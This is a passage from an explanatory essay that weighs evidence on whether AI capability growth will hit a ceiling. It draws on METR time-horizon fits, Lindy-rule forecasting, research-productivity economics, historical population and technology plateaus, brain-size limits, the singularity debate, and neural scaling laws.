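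This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves. Without logarithms, a curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4 has a squared error of 16, while one that misses a 170-minute horizon by only 10% has a squared error of 289. The shape of the sigmoid therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and the earlier exponential growth hardly affects it. By this measure the sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR's curve minimises a different error.

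The intervals matter even more. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Nine months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411. A horizon that started at 56 minutes and doubled every 196 days would have reached about 144 minutes by then, and one that doubled every 109 days would have reached about 308. Both values are well inside the interval. Measurements this rough cannot distinguish two exponentials whose doubling times differ by almost a factor of two, so they cannot date an inflection to a particular day in June.

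### A product of sigmoids

Ge and colleagues' second model offers a reason for a bend. It splits the ability of a language model into two parts, a base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each part. Base and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning became the main source of growth, which kept the total rising. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

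They also prove a theorem about the product of k sigmoids that are identical except for their inflection points, which lie at α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2. Each sigmoid grows exponentially at a rate of 1 well before its inflection and is flat well after it. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product's growth rate starts at k and falls by about 1 at each inflection. With three sigmoids, the rate drops from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. After the last inflection, the product is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

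The theorem shows that a total can keep growing long after some of its parts have stopped. It is weaker support for the claim that AI will plateau, because the plateau follows from the assumption that the number of sigmoids is fixed. If a new technology arrived whenever an old one flattened, growth would never have to stop. The theorem also implies that the growth rate falls throughout the middle period, but METR's doubling times became shorter after 2024.

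Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They tested their models only on the data used to fit them, their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line, and they have not validated the assumption that the two parts multiply. They also left out other sources of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either view. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The version presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract states the same goal.

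### The later readings

Ge and colleagues' data end just before the result for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on their preprint. The model's horizon on the older tasks was 289 minutes, well above the estimated ceiling of 200. The interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one result could not refute it, but including the result would have raised the fitted curve.

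Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives the model's horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes and explains a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. The estimate is 7 hours 11 minutes when only the tasks METR has kept private are counted. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success rates lower the main estimate by up to 35%. Even the lowest of these estimates is more than twice the ceiling that the single sigmoid implies.

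Opus 4.6, measured at about 720 minutes, also exceeded the slower of METR's own trends. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, six months of growth would give about 410 minutes with a doubling time of 196 days and about 890 with one of 89 days. The two-part model did no better than the slower trend. Its forecast stayed close to that trend, which would take GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to a little over six hours by July 2026, so it was already too low in February.

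In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. The Decoder reported that month that METR considered results in this range too unstable to extrapolate from or to compare models exactly.

So the chart could no longer show a bend, even if there was one. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which by the rule above can hide a ceiling until growth is about halfway to it. A ceiling of 24 hours could therefore have gone unnoticed when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. This calculation is crude because several models together provide more information than one. But errors in the estimated lengths of the long tasks affect all the best models, so testing more models doesn't average them out.

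On 20 November, METR published new results with much longer tasks. Their title sums up the difficulty: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker where success requires judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

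That makes a general plateau from June 2026 look unlikely for tasks a program can check, but leaves the question open for other work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

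Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections. He agrees that every exponential must end but objects to the habit of placing the end at the moment of the analysis. The criticism fits their single sigmoid, though he presents it as a prediction and they offered it as a plausible alternative. He also picked all three cases himself, and all three are failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

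He thinks the best way to predict when a growth curve will bend is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will slow. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. He assumes a Pareto distribution, which in its simplest form gives a probability of 7/T that the trend lasts at least T years in total. The chance that it lasts beyond nine years is then 7/9, so the chance that it ends within the next two is

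1 − 7/9 = 22%

The same figure follows if 2026 is a random moment in the trend's life. The trend would end within two years only if more than seven ninths of its life had already passed, which has a probability of two ninths.

The median forecast is another seven years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the average of this distribution is infinite. He admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI, and the forecast depends on the choice of distribution. If the probability fell as 1/T², the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%, and the median would be less than three more years.

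The choice of starting date matters as much. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, which lowers the 22% to 18%. But if the relevant trend is the faster growth since 2024, it is about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within two more. The rule gives no way to choose between these trends.

The rule also assumes that 2026 is a typical moment, but people rarely examine trends at random moments. They pay attention when growth has become spectacular, which may happen more often near its end. The rule also fails badly for anything that wears out. A person of 90 will not live to 180, because ageing makes death more likely each year. Growth towards a ceiling similarly becomes more likely to end as it continues, since every doubling uses up some of the headroom.

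Even if we accept the rule, it is nearly useless for estimating a ceiling. The middle half of Alexander's distribution runs from 2.3 to 21 more years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that is between 7 and 63 doublings, or growth by a factor of between 128 and about 9 × 10^18 before the trend ends. Growth might then only slow down rather than stop.

Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. Someone who claims that AI will never reach a certain level should either model what drives its progress or explain why the default expectation is wrong. The same applies to someone who extends the exponential. Even partial knowledge of the inputs can give a better estimate of when a trend will end than the trend's age does. For example, if progress depends on training computation growing 4.5-fold a year, and developers can afford at most a thousandfold increase, that source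 of growth will run out in about four and a half years, whether the trend began in 2017 or in 2024.

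## Evidence from science, technology and the economy

Research effort is an input with an unusually long record, which economists can compare with the growth it produced. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known comparison. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate can be that of chip density, a crop yield or the productivity of the whole economy. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of them the money could have hired. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce exponential growth for ever.

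### Rising effort and steady growth

Research productivity has fallen in nearly every case they examined. The table uses figures from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
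| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, but the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. The crop figures depend more on which research is counted. They cover only research on better seed. Adding research on crop protection reduces the fall in research productivity for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and productivity for cotton then rises.

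In medicine, Bloom and colleagues use published clinical trials as one measure of research effort. This measure is doubtful because researchers may publish more papers about the same amount of work. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but little more than one in 2006. The years saved per trial had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

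All this fits Jones's law, in which ideas get harder to find at a rate β. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy and 0.2 for chips. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew fast, even though diminishing returns there were the weakest they measured. A steep fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence that a field is close to a limit.

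With β at 0.2, we can estimate that density would still have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. It actually rose about three-million-fold. Under this law, the extra researchers sped up progress, which would have continued without them.

Chip density could still have a ceiling that the record doesn't show. Suppose that density can never exceed ten times its 2014 level, and that this reduces research productivity by the factor 1 − A/K from Verhulst's equation, where A is density and K is its ceiling. In 2014 the factor would have been 0.9, so research productivity would have fallen 20-fold instead of 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues' estimates run from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how they count the industry's research. The effect of the ceiling would therefore have been too small to detect, even though density would have reached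 it in less than seven years at the old pace.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues conclude that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for the world allows effort to grow by at most 5% a year. With β at 3.4, that would support productivity growth of about 1.5% a year. If effort grew by 1% a year, productivity would grow by only 0.3% and take more than two centuries to double, but it would have no ceiling. Bloom and colleagues write in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find* that new concepts have not run out but have become more expensive to find.

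### What counts as one idea

These results depend on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define it as something that raises the level by a fixed percentage, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

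Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues change the unit between cases. For life expectancy, which has risen roughly in a straight line, an idea adds a fixed number of years. For crop yields, an idea adds a percentage, even though Guzey and colleagues say that yields have also risen in a straight line.

The objection is right about the word "ideas", but research productivity still fell in some cases. If corn yields grew by the same number of bushels every year while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher added about 1/23 as many bushels as before. The choice of unit also doesn't affect whether there is a ceiling, because a level that grows without limit does so however one divides it into ideas.

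Another criticism is that returns to research may fall sharply in an old field just as a new one becomes productive, as could have happened with the horse-drawn cart and the car. Bloom and colleagues answer that their figures for the whole economy include new fields and still show a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity, the growth measure behind those figures, is a terrible measure of innovation. At the least, it also reflects how well an economy uses the ideas it already has.

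### Patents and citations

In these data, anything that stops a good idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore use a 45-year record of patenting by all American firms to examine separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents relate to growth. They find that patents per unit of research spending have risen on average. Firms whose patents grow faster still see faster growth in labour productivity, and this link has stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

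The magazine Asterisk gives more detail from a 2025 version of the paper. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the ratio varies too much to be sure of the increase. Breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, so it is hard to attribute the increase to trivial filings. But the stock market value of the average patent had fallen.

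Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets rewarding innovation less than they used to, because less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It does not clearly explain why that happened. Patent counts also respond to changes in law and company strategy, so they cannot show that ideas are as easy to find as ever. But if Asterisk's explanation is even partly right, better policy could remove some of the cause of the slowdown.

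Citations offer another way to measure ideas directly. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published the most widely discussed result in 2023, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They scored each paper by how later work cites it:

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A paper's disruption score is (a − b)/(a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The score is close to 1 for a paper that makes its predecessors obsolete and close to −1 for one that builds on them. In 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

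Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty records produce most of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are zero and the paper automatically scores 1. Most such papers do have references, and these faulty entries are more common in older records. If papers with listed references always averaged 0.05, and the share of entries without references fell from 20% to 2%, the overall average would drop from 0.24 to 0.07 without any change in science.

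Park and colleagues replied that a statistically significant decline remains after excluding these entries. The size of the decline is therefore very uncertain. Even their original result is weak evidence for a ceiling. They found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant, so the stock of important discoveries kept growing. But the number of scientists grew greatly, so a constant number of such papers per year is another sign of diminishing returns.

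### The end of hyperbolic growth

Population has a much longer record than research does. Until the 1960s, it grew faster than exponentially. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who named a day in November 2026 for infinite population, fitted the record in 1960 with a hyperbola:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. On this curve, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

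| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, but the population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. Anyone who tracked only population size would have noticed the slowdown about thirty years late.

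The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that extra output supports more people instead of raising incomes. More people then produce more inventions, which support more people, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Kremer supported this by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

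The mechanism also works if ideas get harder to find, but only up to a point. If x is the share of output that goes to land, the population's growth rate is proportional to

N^(1 − βx)

With x at one third, growth speeds up only if β is below 3. Bloom and colleagues' 3.4 for the modern United States is slightly higher, so the old acceleration suggests that ideas were once easier to find or that a rising share of people had time to look for them. (This is only a rough comparison, because β and x both come from simple models.)

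David Roodman fitted a related model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and published it through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could speed up again, though he did not expect infinite output.

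Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, objects that the model fits recent history badly. Nearly all the growth rates from 1600 to 1970 lie towards the top of the range it predicted, and all those from 1980 to 2019 lie towards the bottom. If decades were independent, four in a row would all fall below the model's median about 6% of the time, so the recent run alone is weak evidence against the model. But together with the long run of high rates before it, it suggests that the model omits some influence on growth that lasts for decades.

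Falling fertility is the obvious candidate to explain the break in growth. Once richer families had fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra people, which ended the feedback in Kremer's model. This explains the break in population growth very well, but only part of the break in output growth. World output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and grows by about 3% now, while population growth fell from roughly 2% to just under 1%. Slower population growth therefore directly accounts for about one of the three lost percentage points.

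The other two points reflect slower growth in output per person. Some of that slowdown came from the end of rapid post-war growth in Western Europe and Japan, which could copy technology the United States already had. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas probably also contributed, but it can't easily explain such a sudden drop, because β acts gradually.

### Has growth already peaked?

Vinding thinks there is a real chance that the world economy will never again grow as fast as it did between 1960 and 1980. His main evidence is that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has halved. Since 1955, it has doubled four times and its growth rate has fallen by almost half.

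He also cites long-range economic projections, most of which show growth continuing to decline, and the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which fell behind its earlier exponential trend after about 2013. His claim that the growth of computation in the largest AI training runs had apparently ended in 2018 is out of date. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this computation has recently been growing 4.5-fold a year.

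The strongest reply to Vinding is that the slowdown had a cause that AI might remove. Growth sped up while extra output supported more people to come up with ideas, and slowed when families chose to have fewer children. If companies can turn output into computing power, and computing power into research, that feedback returns even if birth rates don't change. Sixty years of slower growth are little evidence about an economy in which machines do the research. Vinding answers that people already use machines to improve machines, and that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that growth will speed up, but it can't rule that out.

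Slower percentage growth is much weaker as evidence for a ceiling. If the world economy is eight times as large as in 1965 and grows half as fast, it adds four times as much output each year. On an S-curve, absolute growth falls after the inflection point, so the world economy has not yet reached an inflection point.

A logistic curve can match Vinding's two growth rates, and it puts the ceiling at just under twice today's output. A curve with no ceiling, in which growth is inversely proportional to the cube root of output, matches them equally well, because growth halved while output rose eightfold. The curves differ between those two points. At four times the 1965 output, the logistic curve implies growth of 4.7% a year and the other curve implies 3.8%. The world economy passed that size in the early 2000s, when growth was already closer to 3%. Neither curve fits well, but the logistic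 curve is further off.

The economist Robert Gordon makes a related argument about the United States in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). By his figures, total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, but by only 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014. He attributes the faster growth between 1996 and 2004 to a temporary boost from computers and the internet. In his view, electricity, running water and the car changed life in ways that could happen only once. Later improvements to a house's plumbing, for example, matter far less than first getting running water.

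Gordon's argument is convincing for particular needs. It extends to the whole economy only if no new inventions will be as important as past ones, which the record of past inventions cannot establish.

### Technologies that reached a limit

Some technologies stopped improving in an important respect. This limited what people could do only when nothing else could do the same job.

| Technology | Where it stopped | What came next |
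|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | About 15 lumens of light per watt, because most of the energy becomes heat | LED lamps, which give well over 100 |
| Speed of a single processor core | A few billion cycles per second since the mid-2000s, because of heat | Many cores working in parallel |
| Electric motor | Around 90% efficiency, with a maximum of 100% | Nothing can do this conversion much better |
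| Airliner speed | Just below the speed of sound since the late 1950s | Concorde flew twice as fast from 1976 to 2003, without a successor |

Lamps and processors follow a pattern that the inventor Ray Kurzweil considers universal. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his view that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but successive technologies form a "cascade of S-curves" that keeps overall growth exponential. Motors and airliners show why this is not a law. No motor can be more than 100% efficient, because energy is conserved. A fast airliner is physically possible, but airlines found that too few passengers would pay to fly on one.

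Replacement technologies also have limits. Good-quality white light cannot exceed roughly 300 lumens per watt, so LED lamps may become only two or three times more efficient. People can still get more use from each lumen by lighting only the rooms they are in. Parallel processors only partly replace faster cores, because they help only with work that a computer can divide into parts.

Vinding points out that many machines are now as close to their efficiency limits as electric motors are, so further gains must be small. This constrains growth most where efficiency was its main source. Solar power, by contrast, can keep growing as long as people build more panels, even though the efficiency of each panel has a limit.

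### What a ceiling would look like

Comparing the level with total effort since the beginning, instead of with time, makes it easier to find a ceiling in such records. Suppose that a field's level rises from 1 to 1.26 when total effort doubles. The table shows three ways the level could change with further doublings. In the first, every doubling multiplies the level by 1.26, as Jones's law implies when β is 3. In the second, every doubling adds 0.26, as in Rescher's law of scientific discovery. In the third, every doubling adds half as much as the one before.

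| Total effort | Constant multiple | Constant gain | Halving gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 3.17 | 2.30 | 1.50 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.52 |

Evidence for a ceiling would be gains that add up to a finite total while effort stays level or rises. If effort falls, as it did for supersonic airliners, we can learn hardly anything from a plateau about what was possible.

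American research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s. At that rate, total effort doubles about every 16 years, so it doubled about four and a half times. If each doubling had added half as much to productivity as the one before, yearly productivity gains would have fallen about 23-fold. The growth rate of productivity actually fell by less than half. This is good evidence that the economy has not been approaching a ceiling in this way, although it can't rule out a ceiling far above the present level.

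Shrinking gains alone don't show that there is a ceiling. If the gains in the table fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first one, instead of halving each time, there would be no ceiling. Yet after five doublings the level would be 1.59 instead of 1.50, a difference of only 6%. With constant effort, each doubling takes as long as all the history before it, so better data may take generations to arrive.

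Testing the explanation for the plateau is quicker. Researchers can check whether a second measure has flattened too, whether good ideas are failing to reach the market, and whether well-funded attempts using different methods stop at the same level. If those attempts do stop at the same level, and a known law predicts that level, a ceiling is the best explanation. For electric motors, that law is the conservation of energy. Nobody has found a comparable law that caps an economy's productivity near its present level.

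## Evidence from brains and AI systems

Economic records show no ceiling near the present level, but human brains stopped getting larger over time. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cm³, *Homo erectus* had one of about 900 cm³, and *Homo sapiens* reached roughly today's 1,350 cm³ some 300,000 years ago. Farming, writing and computers all came later, so the plateau in brain size did not cap what people could achieve together.

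### What limits brain size

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, or roughly 20 watts. In a five-year-old the share is closer to two thirds. Natural selection therefore favours a larger brain only if it brings in enough extra food or offspring to make up for the extra energy it uses. This limit on brain size depends on the food supply, and some anthropologists think that cooking raised it.

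Birth limits the size of a baby's head, but a newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, so most of its growth happens after birth. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism is a tighter limit on pregnancy than her pelvis. Both limits affect adult brain size only indirectly.

Longer distances also delay signals in the brain. A signal travelling at 10 metres per second, a typical speed for the brain's long nerve fibres, takes 15 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling the speed takes roughly twice the diameter and therefore four times the cross-section. As brains get larger, either wiring takes up more of their volume or signals take longer to arrive.

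| Limit | Human brain | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts | As much as its operators can supply and pay for |
| Birth | Restricts the newborn's brain | No counterpart |
| Signal delay | 15 milliseconds across 15 centimetres | 15 milliseconds across 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre |

Energy and signal delay limit every physical mind, although at very different sizes. Delay matters more for fast hardware. In 15 milliseconds, a neuron fires at most a few times, while a processor running at two billion cycles per second completes 30 million cycles. A computer 3,000 kilometres across could exist, but its parts would spend most of their time working separately.

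Faster hardware does not necessarily make a mind more intelligent. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. Whether anyone would notice a speed explosion depends on what speeds up. If a simulated society and its whole environment ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice nothing unusual.

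### What larger brains bought

For self-improving AI, the important question is how much new ability comes from using existing ability to build better minds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compares it to *k* in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The first reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 in 1942, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appear with a delay. If it hadn't, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Generation time matters as much here as it does in Ord's models.

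Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence for high returns. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolutionary work as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. By the usual dates, the later step took about 1.6 million years and the earlier one about 2.1 million. Brain size is also evidence, because evolution would not have kept enlarging an organ that needs so many resources if the extra tissue had brought no benefit.

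Yudkowsky calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified". Nobody can put the intelligence of three species on one scale, and brain volume grew by 450 cm³ in each step, which is a smaller percentage increase the second time. He also attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, although chimpanzee brains are about a quarter as large. The record is therefore evidence only against very steep diminishing returns over a threefold range of brain sizes, and it contains no information about minds far beyond the human level.

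His other argument is stronger. People have never been able to use scientific progress to give themselves larger or faster brains, but AI developers can use better hardware and algorithms in the next system. The plateau in human brain size is therefore a poor guide to where AI will stop improving.

Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the 20th century, but in some countries they later fell. The rise is known as the *Flynn effect*, after the researcher James Flynn. Gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so they probably overstate the rise in general ability. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores among Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell.

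Both the rise and the fall also appeared in comparisons between brothers, which points to environmental causes, such as schooling, rather than changes in which families had more children. A biological ceiling would not explain the fall well, because growth levels off under a ceiling, whereas these scores declined. Many people in the same population also score far above the average.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

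In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that high returns on reinvestment would last. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he expects growth to slow because of bottlenecks, physical constraints and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also argues that intelligence grows slowly even when the resources behind it grow fast.

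The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly.

Yudkowsky had called this possible outcome an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose *w* units of cognitive work improve an AI system by the natural logarithm of *w*. A system that invests 1,000 units gains 6.908. If it adds that gain to its original investment, the gain rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. The process converges because the system makes the original investment only once. If it did 1,000 units of new work every year, its total work would grow without limit, and so would the logarithm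 of that total.

One reply to Thorstad is that a straight line in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad also invited his opponents to supply measures that show consistent exponential growth, and METR published its time horizon the next year. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year, while effective compute grew perhaps 13.5-fold a year (4.5-fold from computing power and threefold from better algorithms). The horizon therefore grew roughly as the square root of effective compute. Thorstad is right that the gains were less than proportional to compute, but they were still exponential over time.

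Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises evidence from a single moment. The philosopher David Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that this comparison samples one early point, before researchers had used up the easy improvements. An earlier version of the paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more capable. In Bostrom's model, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He supported his assumption by arguing that computing capacity had doubled regularly under roughly constant effort, but chip research effort had risen 18-fold.

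*Rebooting the singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, answers Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is easier to defend, and they consider it nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offer empirical evidence that strong growth is plausible.

On the EA Forum, a commenter questioned the paper's assumption that ten times as much computing power gives ten times as much research from AI systems, since identical copies share the same blind spots. One of the authors replied that copies of Ava, a talented researcher in his example, could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept less able ones. The commenter thought that a few Avas would be very productive, but that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

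Whether AI progress speeds up can depend on which side of this disagreement is right. If research effort grows only as computing power raised to the power 0.7, a thousand times as many copies do about 126 times as much useful work. But Thorstad's case and the dispute over copies are mainly about the speed of growth. Of his five reasons, only physical constraints could cap growth, and those are still many orders of magnitude away.

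### What scaling laws put a floor under

Neural scaling laws look more like evidence for a cap. They describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws with no lower limit to this error. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added one in 2022:

error = E + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. E is the irreducible error. The other terms shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow, but E stays the same. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, E is 1.69, in the logarithmic units used for prediction error.

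The study's own model, Chinchilla, had an error of about 1.94. If developers divide extra computing power well between model size (N) and training data (D), each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the error above E, the minimum that the fitted formula allows.

| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Excess error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
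| 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 1.72 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.69 |

Even this floor is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and estimated E at 1.82, which reduces Chinchilla's excess error from about 0.25 to 0.16. Both estimates of E are lower than any error in the data, so they rely on extrapolation and may be wrong.

The floor, E, exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor couldn't know whether the next sentence will be about a dog or a cat. E therefore caps how well any model can predict a particular body of text, and its value depends on the text.

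A floor on a model's average prediction error does not cap what the model can do. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a better model gives the right answer a probability of 99% instead of 1%. Its error on that token falls by 4.6, but its average error falls by less than 0.005. A change too small to see on a scaling chart could therefore take a model from failing nearly all such problems to solving nearly all of them. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions, which doesn't aim to predict existing text. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the scaling laws for this kind of training remain largely unpublished.

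The best available evidence on tasks comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces it, estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so new, harder benchmarks can extend the scale. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% better than one that scores 130.

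Epoch's data imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the relationship as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. This matches Thorstad's pattern of linear gains from exponential inputs. But Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale a 15-point gain multiplies capability more than three million times. Neither scale shows the bend that a nearby ceiling would cause.

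### Returns to AI research

Whether AI can speed up its own development depends on how much software improves when research effort increases. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this as the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI systems did all the research using a fixed stock of chips, a number above 1 would mean that progress speeds up, and a number below 1 that it slows down.

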